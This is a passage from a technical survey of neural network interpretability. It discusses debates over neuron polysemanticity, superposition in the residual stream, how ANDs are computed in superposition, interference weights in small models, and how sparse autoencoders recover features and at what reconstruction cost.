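Goodfire's figure also left out the model's shared expert, which runs on every token regardless of routing and which Tigges and colleagues left unchanged. When inneratom-ai included it, the proportion of neurons kept under Goodfire's rule rose from about 8 percent to about 18 percent. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the proportion needed to 12 percent.

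The router may make an expert's neurons look more selective than they are, because it sends the expert only certain tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not run this check on Goodfire's model, and the same explanation may not apply there because the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

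These results weaken the claim that neurons are sparse, at least for dense models, but they don't show that neurons mix unrelated concepts. Even if a person could understand each of the 286,000 neurons that Gemma 3 needs for one token, there would be too many to read, which is the opacity from size that Søgaard described.

The forum user testingthewaters (2026), replying in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts Goodfire used. People want to understand models mainly to predict what they will do in unfamiliar situations, so a description that works on ordinary text may fail where it matters most. The user suggests trying gibberish, malicious prompts, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, among other inputs. The tornado mode partly supports this concern. A function that is rare in one collection of texts could be the main one in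 another, and a researcher who had never seen it would record only one function.

### Who decides what one job is

There is no neutral rule for counting a neuron's jobs. Cammarata notes that the precise percentage depends on choices such as whether to lump together similar idioms in two languages. Tigges and colleagues agree that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on what one treats as a single concept, so they group firings by circuit. This reduces the researcher's discretion, but the researcher still has to decide how similar two circuits must be to form one mode.

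The jump from 1.7 percent to 90 percent is hard to interpret because the models, the tools and the definition of success all changed. Offshoots that now count as related to a neuron's main function might have counted against it in 2023. Someone other than the people making the claim needs to apply one standard to both old and new models. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study of the 90 percent claim.

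Other researchers doubt that much follows from the figure, even if it is right. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of leading models. Hilton's number and Cammarata's are compatible, because labeling each neuron does not explain what the neurons do together. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture.

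Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with the company about an acquisition or a partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This commercial interest is a reason to give extra weight to Arora and colleagues, who work at Transluce and Stanford, and to Shone and Dunlap. They used a different model and different methods, and also found neurons more usable than the field had assumed.

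### Overlap in the residual stream

None of this rules out overlap elsewhere in the network. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a typical transformer but not among its MLP neurons. Her claim applies to well-trained models at or near full capacity, since a network with spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything.

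She gives four reasons. Compression everywhere would cause too much interference. Compression is needed much more in the residual stream, which is narrower and has to carry the results of every layer at once. A network could in theory correct the errors caused by overlap among neurons, but she thinks the drawbacks would probably outweigh the benefits. Her last reason is that parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simple pieces, has found fewer active pieces in MLP layers than there are neurons.

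The sizes of trained networks are good evidence for overlap in the residual stream. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, and each of these roughly 459,000 neurons adds its own vector to a stream 4,096 numbers wide. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs between layers and found that they keep roughly the same meaning across most of them, which suggests that most layers use the stream in the same way and their vectors have to share one space. Many of the vectors may be near-duplicates, but there would have to be over a hundred times fewer distinct meanings than vectors for all the meanings to fit at right angles.

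*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a research note from Anthropic, demonstrates the resulting interference in a trained transformer. The model has one layer, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream only 256 numbers wide. Each input token $i$ writes a vector $e_i$ into the stream, and the model scores each possible next token $j$ with a vector $u_j$. The direct effect of one on the other is

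$$v_{ij}=u_j\cdot e_i$$

which the note calls a virtual weight. There are nearly 17 million of these token-to-token weights, but only about 2 million numbers in the vectors that determine them. Training therefore cannot set each virtual weight separately. Many will take whatever value the overlaps happen to give them.

In one example, the model correctly completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". However, the largest virtual weight from "IN" raises the probability of "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training set, so whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. The only reason the researchers see for its size is that the model is compressing many connections into a small space. Other parts of the model outweigh it, so it does little harm.

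They then removed virtual weights across the whole model, starting with those that affected the output least. Removing 70 percent of them raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, a unit of prediction error. Even so, the model had more helpful virtual weights than parameters, so it seems to hold more useful connections than it could store in separate parameters. Many of these connections may express the same regularity, though, such as that capital letters follow capital letters. The researchers suspect that a better choice of units would need fewer virtual weights.

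This is direct evidence for the first half of premise 2, that training stores features in overlapping directions, but not for the second half. The note describes MLP neurons as polysemantic, but it takes this from earlier work and measures only the learned features it replaces them with. The 2026 evidence suggests instead that most neurons in current models have a main function that a person can describe, though a minority are real mixtures and the number of rare exceptions is unsettled.

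If neurons don't share unrelated features, it is puzzling how a language model can know more facts than it has neurons, a question Linsefors also takes up. Part of the answer may be that combinations of neurons, each with a plain meaning, encode facts, as in Olah's eight-neuron code for coloured shapes. When Shone and Dunlap made models get facts wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, and those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. How much such combinations matter is still unclear, as Cammarata acknowledged to *MIT Technology Review*.

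## Computing with overlapping features

A network has to combine the features it stores. To respond to "New York" as a city, a layer has to combine "New" with "York", since neither word is enough by itself. Each layer reads features from an overlapping code, applies a nonlinear function and writes new features back, and any error it makes becomes part of the next layer's input. Even if we know which features a vector holds, we still have to find out what the layer does with them.

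*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) defines a layer as computing in superposition if it has fewer neurons than output features. If MLP layers do this, that would help explain how a language model can store more facts than it has neurons.

### Many ANDs from few neurons

The usual test case is the logical AND, an output that is 1 if two given features are both active and 0 otherwise. If each feature is either 0 or 1, a single neuron can compute it as $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$. But 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs, so computing every AND this way takes 499,500 neurons.

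In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) need far fewer neurons because each one helps detect many pairs of features. They connect each neuron to a random subset of the features with weight 1 and give it a bias of −1, so it fires whenever at least two features in its subset are active. To check whether both features in a particular pair are active, they average the outputs of all the neurons connected to both.

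Suppose there are 10,000 neurons, and each connects to any given feature with probability 0.05. About 25 neurons then connect to both features in a typical pair. If three features are active, the readings are as follows.

| Active members of the pair | Other active features | Average reading |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 + 0.05 = 1.05 |
| One | 2 | 2 × 0.05 = 0.10 |
| Neither | 3 | about 0.007 |

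A threshold at one half gives the right answer for nearly every pair, but it fails if many features are active. With 20 active features, a pair with only one active member has an average reading of 19 × 0.05 = 0.95, which looks like a true AND.

For a fixed number of active features, Hänni and colleagues prove that the number of neurons has to grow only as a power of $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of input features. But their proof uses $(\log n)^8$, which Shi and colleagues calculate is about 25 billion for a million features. The layer also has to be wider if its inputs are in superposition, because each neuron then picks up interference from every feature in its subset. For that case, the paper's theorem gives a width of roughly $\sqrt n$ and its abstract gives $n^{2/3}$, both far below the number of feature pairs.

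Hänni and colleagues prove that a layer with random weights also works if it is wide enough, because every AND can be read from it with a readout chosen to suit the weights. A linear probe may therefore find a combination of features that the model never uses. They advise caution about features from sparse autoencoders for the same reason.

### How much one layer can compute

The all-pairs network always computes the same list of outputs, but the features a trained network has to compute depend on its data, so its weights have to specify which ones. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) derives a limit from this requirement.

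Suppose one network design must be able to produce any given list of $N$ ANDs in any order, depending only on its weights. There are $N!$ possible orders, so the weights need at least $N!$ different settings. Distinguishing that many settings takes $\log_2 N!$ bits, which is on the order of $N\log N$. A layer of width $m$ has about $m^2$ weights. If the number of layers and the precision of each weight are fixed, $m^2$ must be at least on the order of $N\log N$, so the width must be at least on the order of

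$$\sqrt{N\log N}$$

The result also holds, with a longer proof, for networks that make some errors.

The width needed to store $N$ features grows only as $\log N$ if few are active at once. Two thousand dimensions have room for 485 million nearly perpendicular directions, but the weights allow far fewer outputs. A 2,000-by-2,000 matrix of 8-bit weights holds 32 million bits, which is enough to specify the order of about 1.7 million outputs.

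Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to their limit. It needs a width on the order of $\sqrt N\log N$, makes no errors, and can feed its outputs into another network of the same kind. The basic version allows only a small fixed number of active features. Allowing $k$ active features multiplies the required size by up to about $k2^k\log n$, and for $k=20$, $k2^k$ alone is about 21 million. It is therefore unclear how close a real layer could come to the limit.

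The limit applies to a design that must handle every list, so a network built for one fixed task can be narrower. Shi and colleagues explain that this is why the all-pairs network does not contradict the limit.

The limited width of the stored vector is a smaller problem. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give every AND its own readout neuron and calculate how wide the vector storing the inputs must be. With 20 of 10,000 features active, their formulas give about 2,700 to 3,900 dimensions for all 50 million pairs, depending on the threshold and the standard of accuracy. Vompa's formula for reading the features alone gave 2,300. Errors in such a layer occur in groups, because one unusually noisy feature disturbs every pair that includes it.

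### Keeping errors from growing

An AND adds two readings, so in the worst case it also adds their errors. If each reading is off by 0.1, the output may be off by 0.2, and after two more layers of ANDs it may be off by 0.8. A deep network that computes in superposition therefore needs some way to reduce the errors in its features before they build up over many layers.

One way is to round them. The function

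$$2\,\text{ReLU}(z-\tfrac14)-2\,\text{ReLU}(z-\tfrac34)$$

turns every reading below 1/4 into 0 and every reading above 3/4 into 1. A layer with fewer neurons than features can't do this for one feature at a time, so Hänni and colleagues combine rounding with a random code that spreads each feature over many neurons. By alternating these correction layers with layers of ANDs, a network of width $m$ can run a logical circuit about $m^{1.5}$ features wide through many layers, for all but a tiny fraction of inputs. For a width of 4,096, that is about 262,000 features, leaving out logarithmic factors.

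Rounding works only if there is a clear gap between the readings for absent and present features. Hänni and colleagues prove that without this gap, a linear probe can sometimes separate two features perfectly even though no MLP layer can make their AND linearly separable.

There is some evidence that language models correct errors like this. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) disturbed models' activation vectors and measured how much the outputs changed. They split each disturbance into components along feature directions and estimated the power $p$ to which the model's response raises those components. If $p=2$, the response can single out no more directions than the residual stream has dimensions, but this limit disappears when $p>2$. They found $p>2$ for directions from sparse autoencoders and from contrasts between inputs,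 but $p\approx2$ for random directions. This fits the theory, although a network could have other reasons to suppress noise along the directions it uses.

### The dispute over compressed computation

Researchers designed these networks by hand, so they don't show what training would find. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to output the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features. Its loss was lower than that of a network that computes 50 of these functions perfectly and ignores the rest. They took this as evidence that the network computed more functions than it had neurons, and called the model *compressed computation*.

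Bhagat and colleagues disagreed in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*. The model had a residual connection that carried its input past the neurons along slightly overlapping directions. They showed that this changed the task to

$$y=\text{ReLU}(x)+Mx$$

where the matrix $M$ mixes a little of each feature into the outputs for the others. The model's advantage came from fitting this unintended mixture. When they removed $M$, the advantage disappeared, even if they first trained the model with the mixture and then continued without it.

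Heimersheim, who co-wrote that critique, later helped produce a version that does seem to compute in superposition. In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection and trained the network to minimise the fourth power of its errors. It then computed all 100 functions about equally well, whereas with squared errors it still computed half of them and ignored the others. Under the fourth-power loss, the solution that computes only half the functions had a loss 28 times as high as the trained network's.

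The exponent applied to the errors affects whether a network should spread its error across functions. Suppose it can either compute one function perfectly and make an error of 1 on another, or make an error of 0.8 on both. The squared errors total 1 in the first case and 1.28 in the second, so computing only one function well is better. The fourth powers total 1 and 0.82, so spreading the error is better. Every exponent above 2 that the researchers tried led to the error being spread.

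They then worked out how the network does it. Each feature activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. When they moved one feature's activations onto another feature's neurons, the strongest output always switched to the second feature. Given the list of sets, weights built from three numbers give a loss within 13 percent of the trained network's.

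Every neuron in this network is polysemantic, yet people can describe almost everything it does in a few lines, so computing in superposition does not by itself make a network unreadable. But the researchers knew the 100 features and the task in advance, which nobody does for a language model. Language models also train on a different loss, so it is unclear whether features share neurons this way in their MLP layers. Linsefors expects they do not.

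### Connections that come from overlap

Even with a complete and correct list of the features in two layers, researchers would still need to know how the first set affects the second. Overlap in the residual stream also connects unrelated features, as it does unrelated tokens in Anthropic's one-layer model. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these connections interference weights and study them in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal and preliminary note from Anthropic.

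Their simplest example reinterprets the earlier toy model as a circuit that copies each feature from input to output. In the pentagon, where five features share two dimensions, an ideal copying circuit would connect each feature to itself with weight 1 and to the other four with weight 0. The actual weights are the inner products of the directions. If the directions have length 1, each feature's weights are

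$$1,\quad 0.31,\quad -0.81,\quad -0.81,\quad 0.31$$

Only 5 of the 25 weights in the circuit do any copying. The other 20 exist because the directions overlap, so someone who assumed that every weight was a meaningful connection would look for a purpose these 20 don't have.

When a small network was trained twice from different random starting points, the useful weights agreed between runs but the interference weights were unrelated. In a more realistic toy model built by Olah and colleagues, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, the two kinds of weights overlapped in size, so discarding small weights does not reliably separate them. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes a learned method that filters the weights of a similar toy model better than the alternatives tested. The filtered network had a lower loss than the original.

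Researchers can avoid much of the problem by explaining one output at a time. Only a small share of features are active on any one input, and many interference weights connect features that are never active together. Olah and colleagues say this was the main reason Anthropic's researchers turned to *attribution graphs*, which trace the effects of features on a single prompt. But such a graph doesn't show how the model will behave on other prompts. Olah and colleagues think interference weights may be the fundamental bottleneck to understanding that broader behavior.

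### Effective weights and helpful weights

Anthropic's August 2026 study, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, examined these weights in a trained one-layer transformer. This is the model in which the token "IN" wrongly promotes "utions". The researchers replaced its MLP neurons with 4,096 learned features and wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The model's 2.9 million parameters became 331 million virtual weights, and the researchers scored them in two ways:

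- **Effectiveness** is how much the model's output probabilities change if a weight is removed, whether for better or worse.
- **Helpfulness** is how much the model's average loss rises if a weight is removed. It is negative for a harmful weight.

For a weight $w$ that leads directly to output token $j$, effectiveness is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big]$$

where $s$ is the activity of the weight's source and $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to token $j$. A large weight has almost no effect if other parts of the model have already made its target very unlikely. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective ones from that token. Ranking by effectiveness moves it far down the list and puts "E", the correct ending of ACETYLCHOLINE, in second place.

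Across the whole model, helpful and harmful weights came in all sizes. Almost all of the most effective weights were helpful, and the most effective helpful weight in each family was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. At moderate effectiveness, helpful and harmful weights were mixed.

Even when a feature has a clear meaning, its largest weights can give a wrong explanation of how it works. One feature fires on line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive incoming weights come from positions in the text, and the weight from the line-break token is small. The position weights mostly cancel against position information that arrives through attention. The feature depends on attention to detect code, and negative weights from other whitespace tokens stop it from firing on those tokens.

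Removing interference weights also left too many weights to read. Nearly half of the weights in a random sample were helpful on average. The researchers estimate that keeping only the most helpful 2.4 percent would preserve 90 percent of the total helpfulness, but that is still about 8 million weights. They hope to find better units, which might group tokens by language or part of speech so that one connection could replace many.

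These results make premise 3 harder to refute, because features can be readable when the connections between them are not. But they don't establish the premise, since the researchers could identify particular interference weights and explain why they exist. Scale is the more immediate obstacle. Two layers with ten million features each would have 100 trillion possible connections, and measuring how much every weight helps would have taken too much computation even in this tiny model. Splitting the weights into simpler parts may provide better units of analysis, though the researchers expect similar interference between those parts.

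Anyone who filters out interference weights is describing a slightly different network from the real one. Other parts of the model outweigh "utions" on the training text, but may not on unusual input. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. They think researchers can probably ignore these weights when checking whether a model has harmful aims, but they are not fully convinced.

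## How sparse dictionaries separate overlapping features

A person who knows a network's feature directions can read an overlapping code, at least when few features are active. Premise 3 is therefore most plausible as a claim that nobody can find the directions. The main reply is that researchers can learn these directions from examples, using a method from 1990s neuroscience.

### Sparse coding

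Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, wanted to explain why many cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at one place and angle. They supposed that any small patch of a natural image is a sum of a few patterns from a large set. They knew neither the patterns $\phi_i$ nor the amount $a_i$ of each in a given patch $I$, so they searched for both by minimising

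$$\Big\lVert I-\sum_i a_i\phi_i\Big\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i S(a_i)$$

The first term is the error in rebuilding the patch. The second uses a function $S$, such as the absolute value, and is smaller when the activity is concentrated in a few amounts than when it is spread over many. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first.

The algorithm alternates between finding the best amounts of each pattern for each patch, with the patterns held fixed, and adjusting the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error. After about 400,000 patches from photographs of nature, 192 initially random patterns had come to resemble a set of edges, much like those the cells prefer. Olshausen and Field also made artificial images from known patterns, some of which overlapped, and the algorithm recovered these patterns. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) examines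 the case in which the patterns outnumber the dimensions of the input.

Sparsity makes it possible to separate overlapping features because an input with one active feature produces a vector that points exactly along that feature's direction. If enough inputs have few active features, the directions can be identified from the data.

### Inside a sparse autoencoder

Searching for the best amounts separately for every input is slow, and a language model produces billions of activation vectors. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the search with one quick calculation. For an activation vector $x$, Bricken and colleagues used

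$$f=\text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\big),\qquad \hat x=W_d f+b_d$$

1. The encoder subtracts a learned constant $b_d$ from $x$, multiplies by the matrix $W_e$ and adds the biases $b_e$. This gives one score for each latent.
2. The ReLU turns negative scores into zero, which leaves most latents inactive.
3. The decoder multiplies each remaining value by that latent's direction, a column of $W_d$ with length 1, and adds up the results. These columns are the dictionary.
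4. Training adjusts all the weights and biases to minimise $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$, averaged over many activation vectors.

Researchers train the SAE without giving it a list of concepts. They also give it no information about how later layers use $x$, so they can use the effects in those layers as a separate check on the features it finds.

Bricken and colleagues chose this simple encoder partly because it scales to large datasets. They also worried that stronger methods might recover features that the network cannot access, whereas an SAE is about as powerful as an MLP layer. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) stress that a one-step encoder can't recover every code that a full search could. They report that more expressive encoders recover more and give more interpretable results.

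### Three directions recovered from a plane

Take again three features in a plane whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1=(1,0),\quad d_2=(-0.5,\,0.87),\quad d_3=(-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

Suppose that three features are represented in two dimensions and only one is active at a time. The first coordinate is nonzero for all three features, so it doesn't correspond to any single one. Rotating the axes doesn't help, because two axes cannot line up with three directions. But a plot of the activation vectors from a few hundred inputs will show three spokes, one for each feature.

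An SAE with three latents can use these directions for both its encoder and its dictionary, with all biases at zero. When only one feature is active, the SAE recovers its value exactly, as the earlier decoder with a ReLU did. For example, if only the second feature is active and its value is 2, the activation vector is $(-1, 1.73)$, and the SAE returns $2d_2$, the same vector.

Other dictionaries rebuild the vector just as accurately.

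| Dictionary | Active latents for $(-1, 1.73)$ | Error | Sum of latent values |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d_1, d_2, d_3$ | One, with value 2 | 0 | 2 |
| The opposite directions $-d_1, -d_2, -d_3$ | Two, each with value 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Both directions along each axis | Two, with values 1 and 1.73 | 0 | 2.73 |

The dictionary in the last row can rebuild every point in the plane, whatever the features are, so its perfect score is no evidence about them. Only the penalty on the sum of latent values favours the first row. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves more generally that, as features become extremely sparse, the true directions minimise the SAE's loss if there are enough latents and no two directions have a positive overlap. The triangle satisfies this overlap condition, but a space of $m$ dimensions can contain at most $2m$ such directions. The theorem therefore doesn't apply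 to a code with ten times as many features as dimensions.

### A one-layer model

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues applied SAEs to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors and studied one with 4,096 latents in detail.

To label a latent, researchers look at texts that activate it, from weakly to strongly, and at the next tokens it makes more likely. For example, one latent responds to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens, but 81 percent of the tokens on which the latent was active and 98 percent of those on which it was strongly active. When researchers removed the latent's contribution, the model got worse at predicting Arabic script.

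No neuron had this role. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and the latent's direction had sizeable entries for 27 neurons. An SAE trained on a second transformer, which differed only in its random starting point, had a latent whose activity correlated at 0.91 with the first latent's.

Thousands of latents are too many to label by hand, so the team had Claude write a description of each from examples, then use the description alone to predict the latent's activity on new text. Its predictions were considerably better for latents than for neurons. Claude was also right 74 percent of the time about which tokens a latent would make more likely, compared with 58 percent for neurons and 50 percent for guessing.

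One of the researchers scored 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which, rating several ranges of activation strength separately for each latent. The median score was 12 out of 14 for latents and 0 for neurons. A score of 12 meant that the rater had a confident, specific interpretation that also fitted the latent's effects. The difference is very large, but it comes from a single rater and a tiny model. The 2026 studies found neurons in larger models much easier to interpret.

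The team also replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction. The model kept 79 percent of the benefit it normally gets from its MLP layer, and 94.5 percent with the largest dictionary.

### Thirty-four million latents

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tried the method on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations.

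Many latents were more abstract than those in the one-layer model. One responded to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the SAE had been trained only on text. Another responded to errors in computer code, including misspelled variable names and division by zero, but not to misspellings in English prose.

The researchers then *clamped* latents, which means fixing them at a chosen value while the model ran:

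- With the bridge latent at ten times its highest observed value, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.
- With the code-error latent at a high value, the model invented an error message for correct code. At a negative value, it gave the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug.
- With a latent for addition at a high value, the model answered 3 when asked for the output of a function that multiplied 1 by 2.

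These effects match the labels, which the researchers had based only on when the latents were active. But the latents were set to values far outside their normal range, and successful steering is generally poor evidence about how a model represents a concept. Switching latents off is a more natural test. After the prompt 'John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels', two latents contributed most to the answer "sad". One responded to a wish to be alone and the other to sadness.

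The SAE's latents differed from the model's neurons. In a sample of latents from the smallest dictionary, 82 percent had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer. Randomly chosen latents also scored higher than randomly chosen neurons on automated tests of interpretability and specificity.

Larger dictionaries contained rarer concepts and finer distinctions. A latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two latents in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Templeton and colleagues found that a concept has about an even chance of getting its own latent when its frequency in the training data is roughly one divided by the number of working latents. By that rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs about a billion working latents for an even chance of getting its own. The largest dictionary had only about 12 million, because roughly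 two thirds of its latents never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

### Tests with human readers

Researchers usually rate latents they made themselves. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, instead recruited 481 people online to compare neurons and dictionary directions in two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. Of these, 392 completed the experiments successfully. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or direction and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two further images belonged with the strongly activating ones.

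| Experiment | Network | Correct with directions | Correct with neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | ResNet50 | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| Harder task | ResNet50 | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| Harder task | VGG16 | 81.5% | 77.1% |

People could sometimes succeed at the original task by noticing that only one set contained monkeys, without finding the relevant pattern. The researchers therefore chose weakly activating images from similar categories for the harder task, though they think this only partly solved the problem.

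Directions did better in all three experiments, and people found them easier to recognise in deeper layers. But the gap was only four to nine percentage points, and neurons also scored well above the 50 percent expected from guessing. The experiments didn't use SAEs. For each neuron, the researchers took the 300 images that activated it most and split the whole layer's activity on those images into ten non-negative parts. They tested the part that was most often the strongest. The results show that a combination of neurons can be easier to recognise than a single neuron, but ten directions are far fewer than the layer's dimensions, so the experiments don't test a dictionary that is larger than the layer.

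Studies of older word embeddings found bigger differences. In one test, people pick the odd word out of a list such as "one, two, three, elephant". The task is easy if the related words come from a single readable coordinate. Klindt and colleagues report that when Murphy and colleagues replaced a standard compressed embedding with a sparse one in 2012, precision rose from 46 to 92 percent.

### When the dictionary is unique

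Good labels would mean less if many equally good dictionaries existed. Statisticians call a dictionary *identifiable* if the data determine it, apart from the order and scale of its entries. *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) starts from the finding that networks store concepts linearly in superposition and builds on it to extract interpretable features from otherwise opaque networks. The argument has three steps, which the 2025 version sets out in detail.

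According to a theorem about classifiers, if certain variables generate the data in a suitable way and training reaches the best possible loss, the network's activation vector is a linear function of those variables. Each variable then corresponds to a direction, as the linear representation hypothesis requires. However, the theorem assumes that the network has as many dimensions as there are variables, and Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that superposition violates this assumption.

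The next step is to separate the directions. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) proves that a dataset can determine its dictionary under what it calls the spark condition, which requires that no two different codes with at most $k$ active features produce the same vector. For a dictionary of $m$ directions, a suitable set of

$$k\binom{m}{k}^2$$

samples is enough. For three features with one active at a time, that is nine samples. For 10,000 features with 20 active, it is more than $10^{124}$. This number is sufficient rather than necessary, but a guarantee that needs so many samples can't explain why SAEs work on a few billion. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends the guarantee to noisy data, where the dictionary is unique up to a small error. It also proves a partial version for learned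 dictionaries with too many entries, which is useful because nobody knows the number of features in advance.

Finally, researchers can't observe the true features directly to check whether they have found them. Klindt and colleagues propose judging by interpretability instead, on the assumption that a true feature is easier for people to understand than a mixture of several. That assumption is reasonable for features such as elephants and balls. But a network may use properties people have no concept for, in which case the assumption would favour the wrong dictionary. It also takes for granted part of what a defender of premise 3 denies.

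### Two dictionaries for the same network

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, test identifiability without knowing the true features. They train the same kind of sparse autoencoder twice from different random starting points and check whether the two learned dictionaries agree. If they don't, at least one must be wrong about the network's features.

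Even a known dictionary may not settle which latents are active. If it contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), the vector (1, 1) could be the first two directions together or the third alone. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, any encoder has a rival that rebuilds the data within the same error but activates different latents on some inputs. They also prove that two SAEs will nearly agree if

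- both have a low reconstruction error;
- directions that are active on the same input, or on any two inputs taken together, are nearly at right angles; and
- features occur in varied combinations, so that no two always appear together.

The disagreement goes to zero as the reconstruction error does. The guarantee therefore depends on both accurate reconstruction and the other conditions.

They tested this on artificial data, with 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions and a few active at a time. Two runs of a standard SAE produced quite different dictionaries. An improved SAE allowed negative values, encouraged active directions to be nearly perpendicular and encoded each vector in several steps. Two runs of this version produced almost identical dictionaries, and on average 99.7 percent of the latents that were active in either run were active in both. An overlapping code can therefore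 be recoverable even with more than five times as many directions as dimensions.

Results were much worse on a real language model, Pythia-160M, even though the activation vectors and dictionaries were the same sizes as before. Two runs of the standard SAE shared only about 40 percent of their active latents. The improved SAE had the lowest reconstruction error of the four versions tested, but its runs shared only 38 percent. A simpler version, which only added negative values, reached 63 percent with a higher error. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in poor solutions. Another possible explanation is that the activations are not sparse sums of fixed directions, as with the curve that represents character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

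### From a good description to the network's own features

A dictionary could also be stable, accurate and easy to read because it describes the training texts rather than the network. For example, Arabic text differs from English whatever a model does with it. To test this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their transformer and trained an SAE on the resulting activations. Many latents responded to single tokens, and they could find no sensible interpretation for most of the others. The structure they had found in the trained model therefore came partly from its training. The effects of removing a latent are more direct evidence that it describes the network, because the SAE is trained without information about the network's later calculations.

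A *transcoder* applies the same idea to an MLP layer's computation, using sparse latents to predict the layer's output from its input. Each latent has a condition that activates it and a fixed effect on the output, so researchers can trace connections between features through the layer.

Defenders of the method conclude that overlapping codes looked unreadable only because people were examining them in the wrong *basis*, or set of directions. The small code for French, sport and questions was unreadable one number at a time but easy to read along the right directions. On this view, a trained network differs mainly in needing more directions than it has dimensions. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2026) replaced the units of image networks with SAE latents. The measured similarity between different networks typically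 increased, as did their similarity to brain recordings. This gives the view some support, because we would expect such increases if the networks represent similar features but combine them differently in their units.

The argument from the wrong basis refutes premise 3 if the premise means that overlap prevents people from finding any readable parts. The Arabic latent is a counterexample, since it has a clear meaning and a matching effect but no corresponding neuron. These results don't refute the weaker premise that much of the code will remain unreadable. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the dictionaries may have left up to 35 percent of the variance in the activations unexplained, and the model may use some of what they missed.

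## What sparse dictionaries miss

An SAE that leaves a third of the variance unexplained may have lost only noise, or it may have lost information the model uses. One test is to replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, run the later layers on it, and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token.

### The cost of inserting an SAE

The usual score, called *loss recovered*, compares the damage with the damage from setting the whole vector to zero:

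$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{model}}}$$

Suppose the loss is 2 for the intact model, 2.5 with the SAE, and 12 with the vector zeroed. The score is then (12 − 2.5)/(12 − 2), or 95 percent. Zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction would score well. A rise from 2 to 2.5 is also worse than the score suggests, because the last small reductions in loss take most of the compute in training. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses this score with the same baseline.

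A more informative measure is how much compute it would take to train an ordinary model to the same loss. When a team at OpenAI inserted a single SAE into GPT-4, the loss rose to that of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute, according to *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025). To trace a computation through a whole network, researchers need a dictionary at every layer, and each one adds its own errors.

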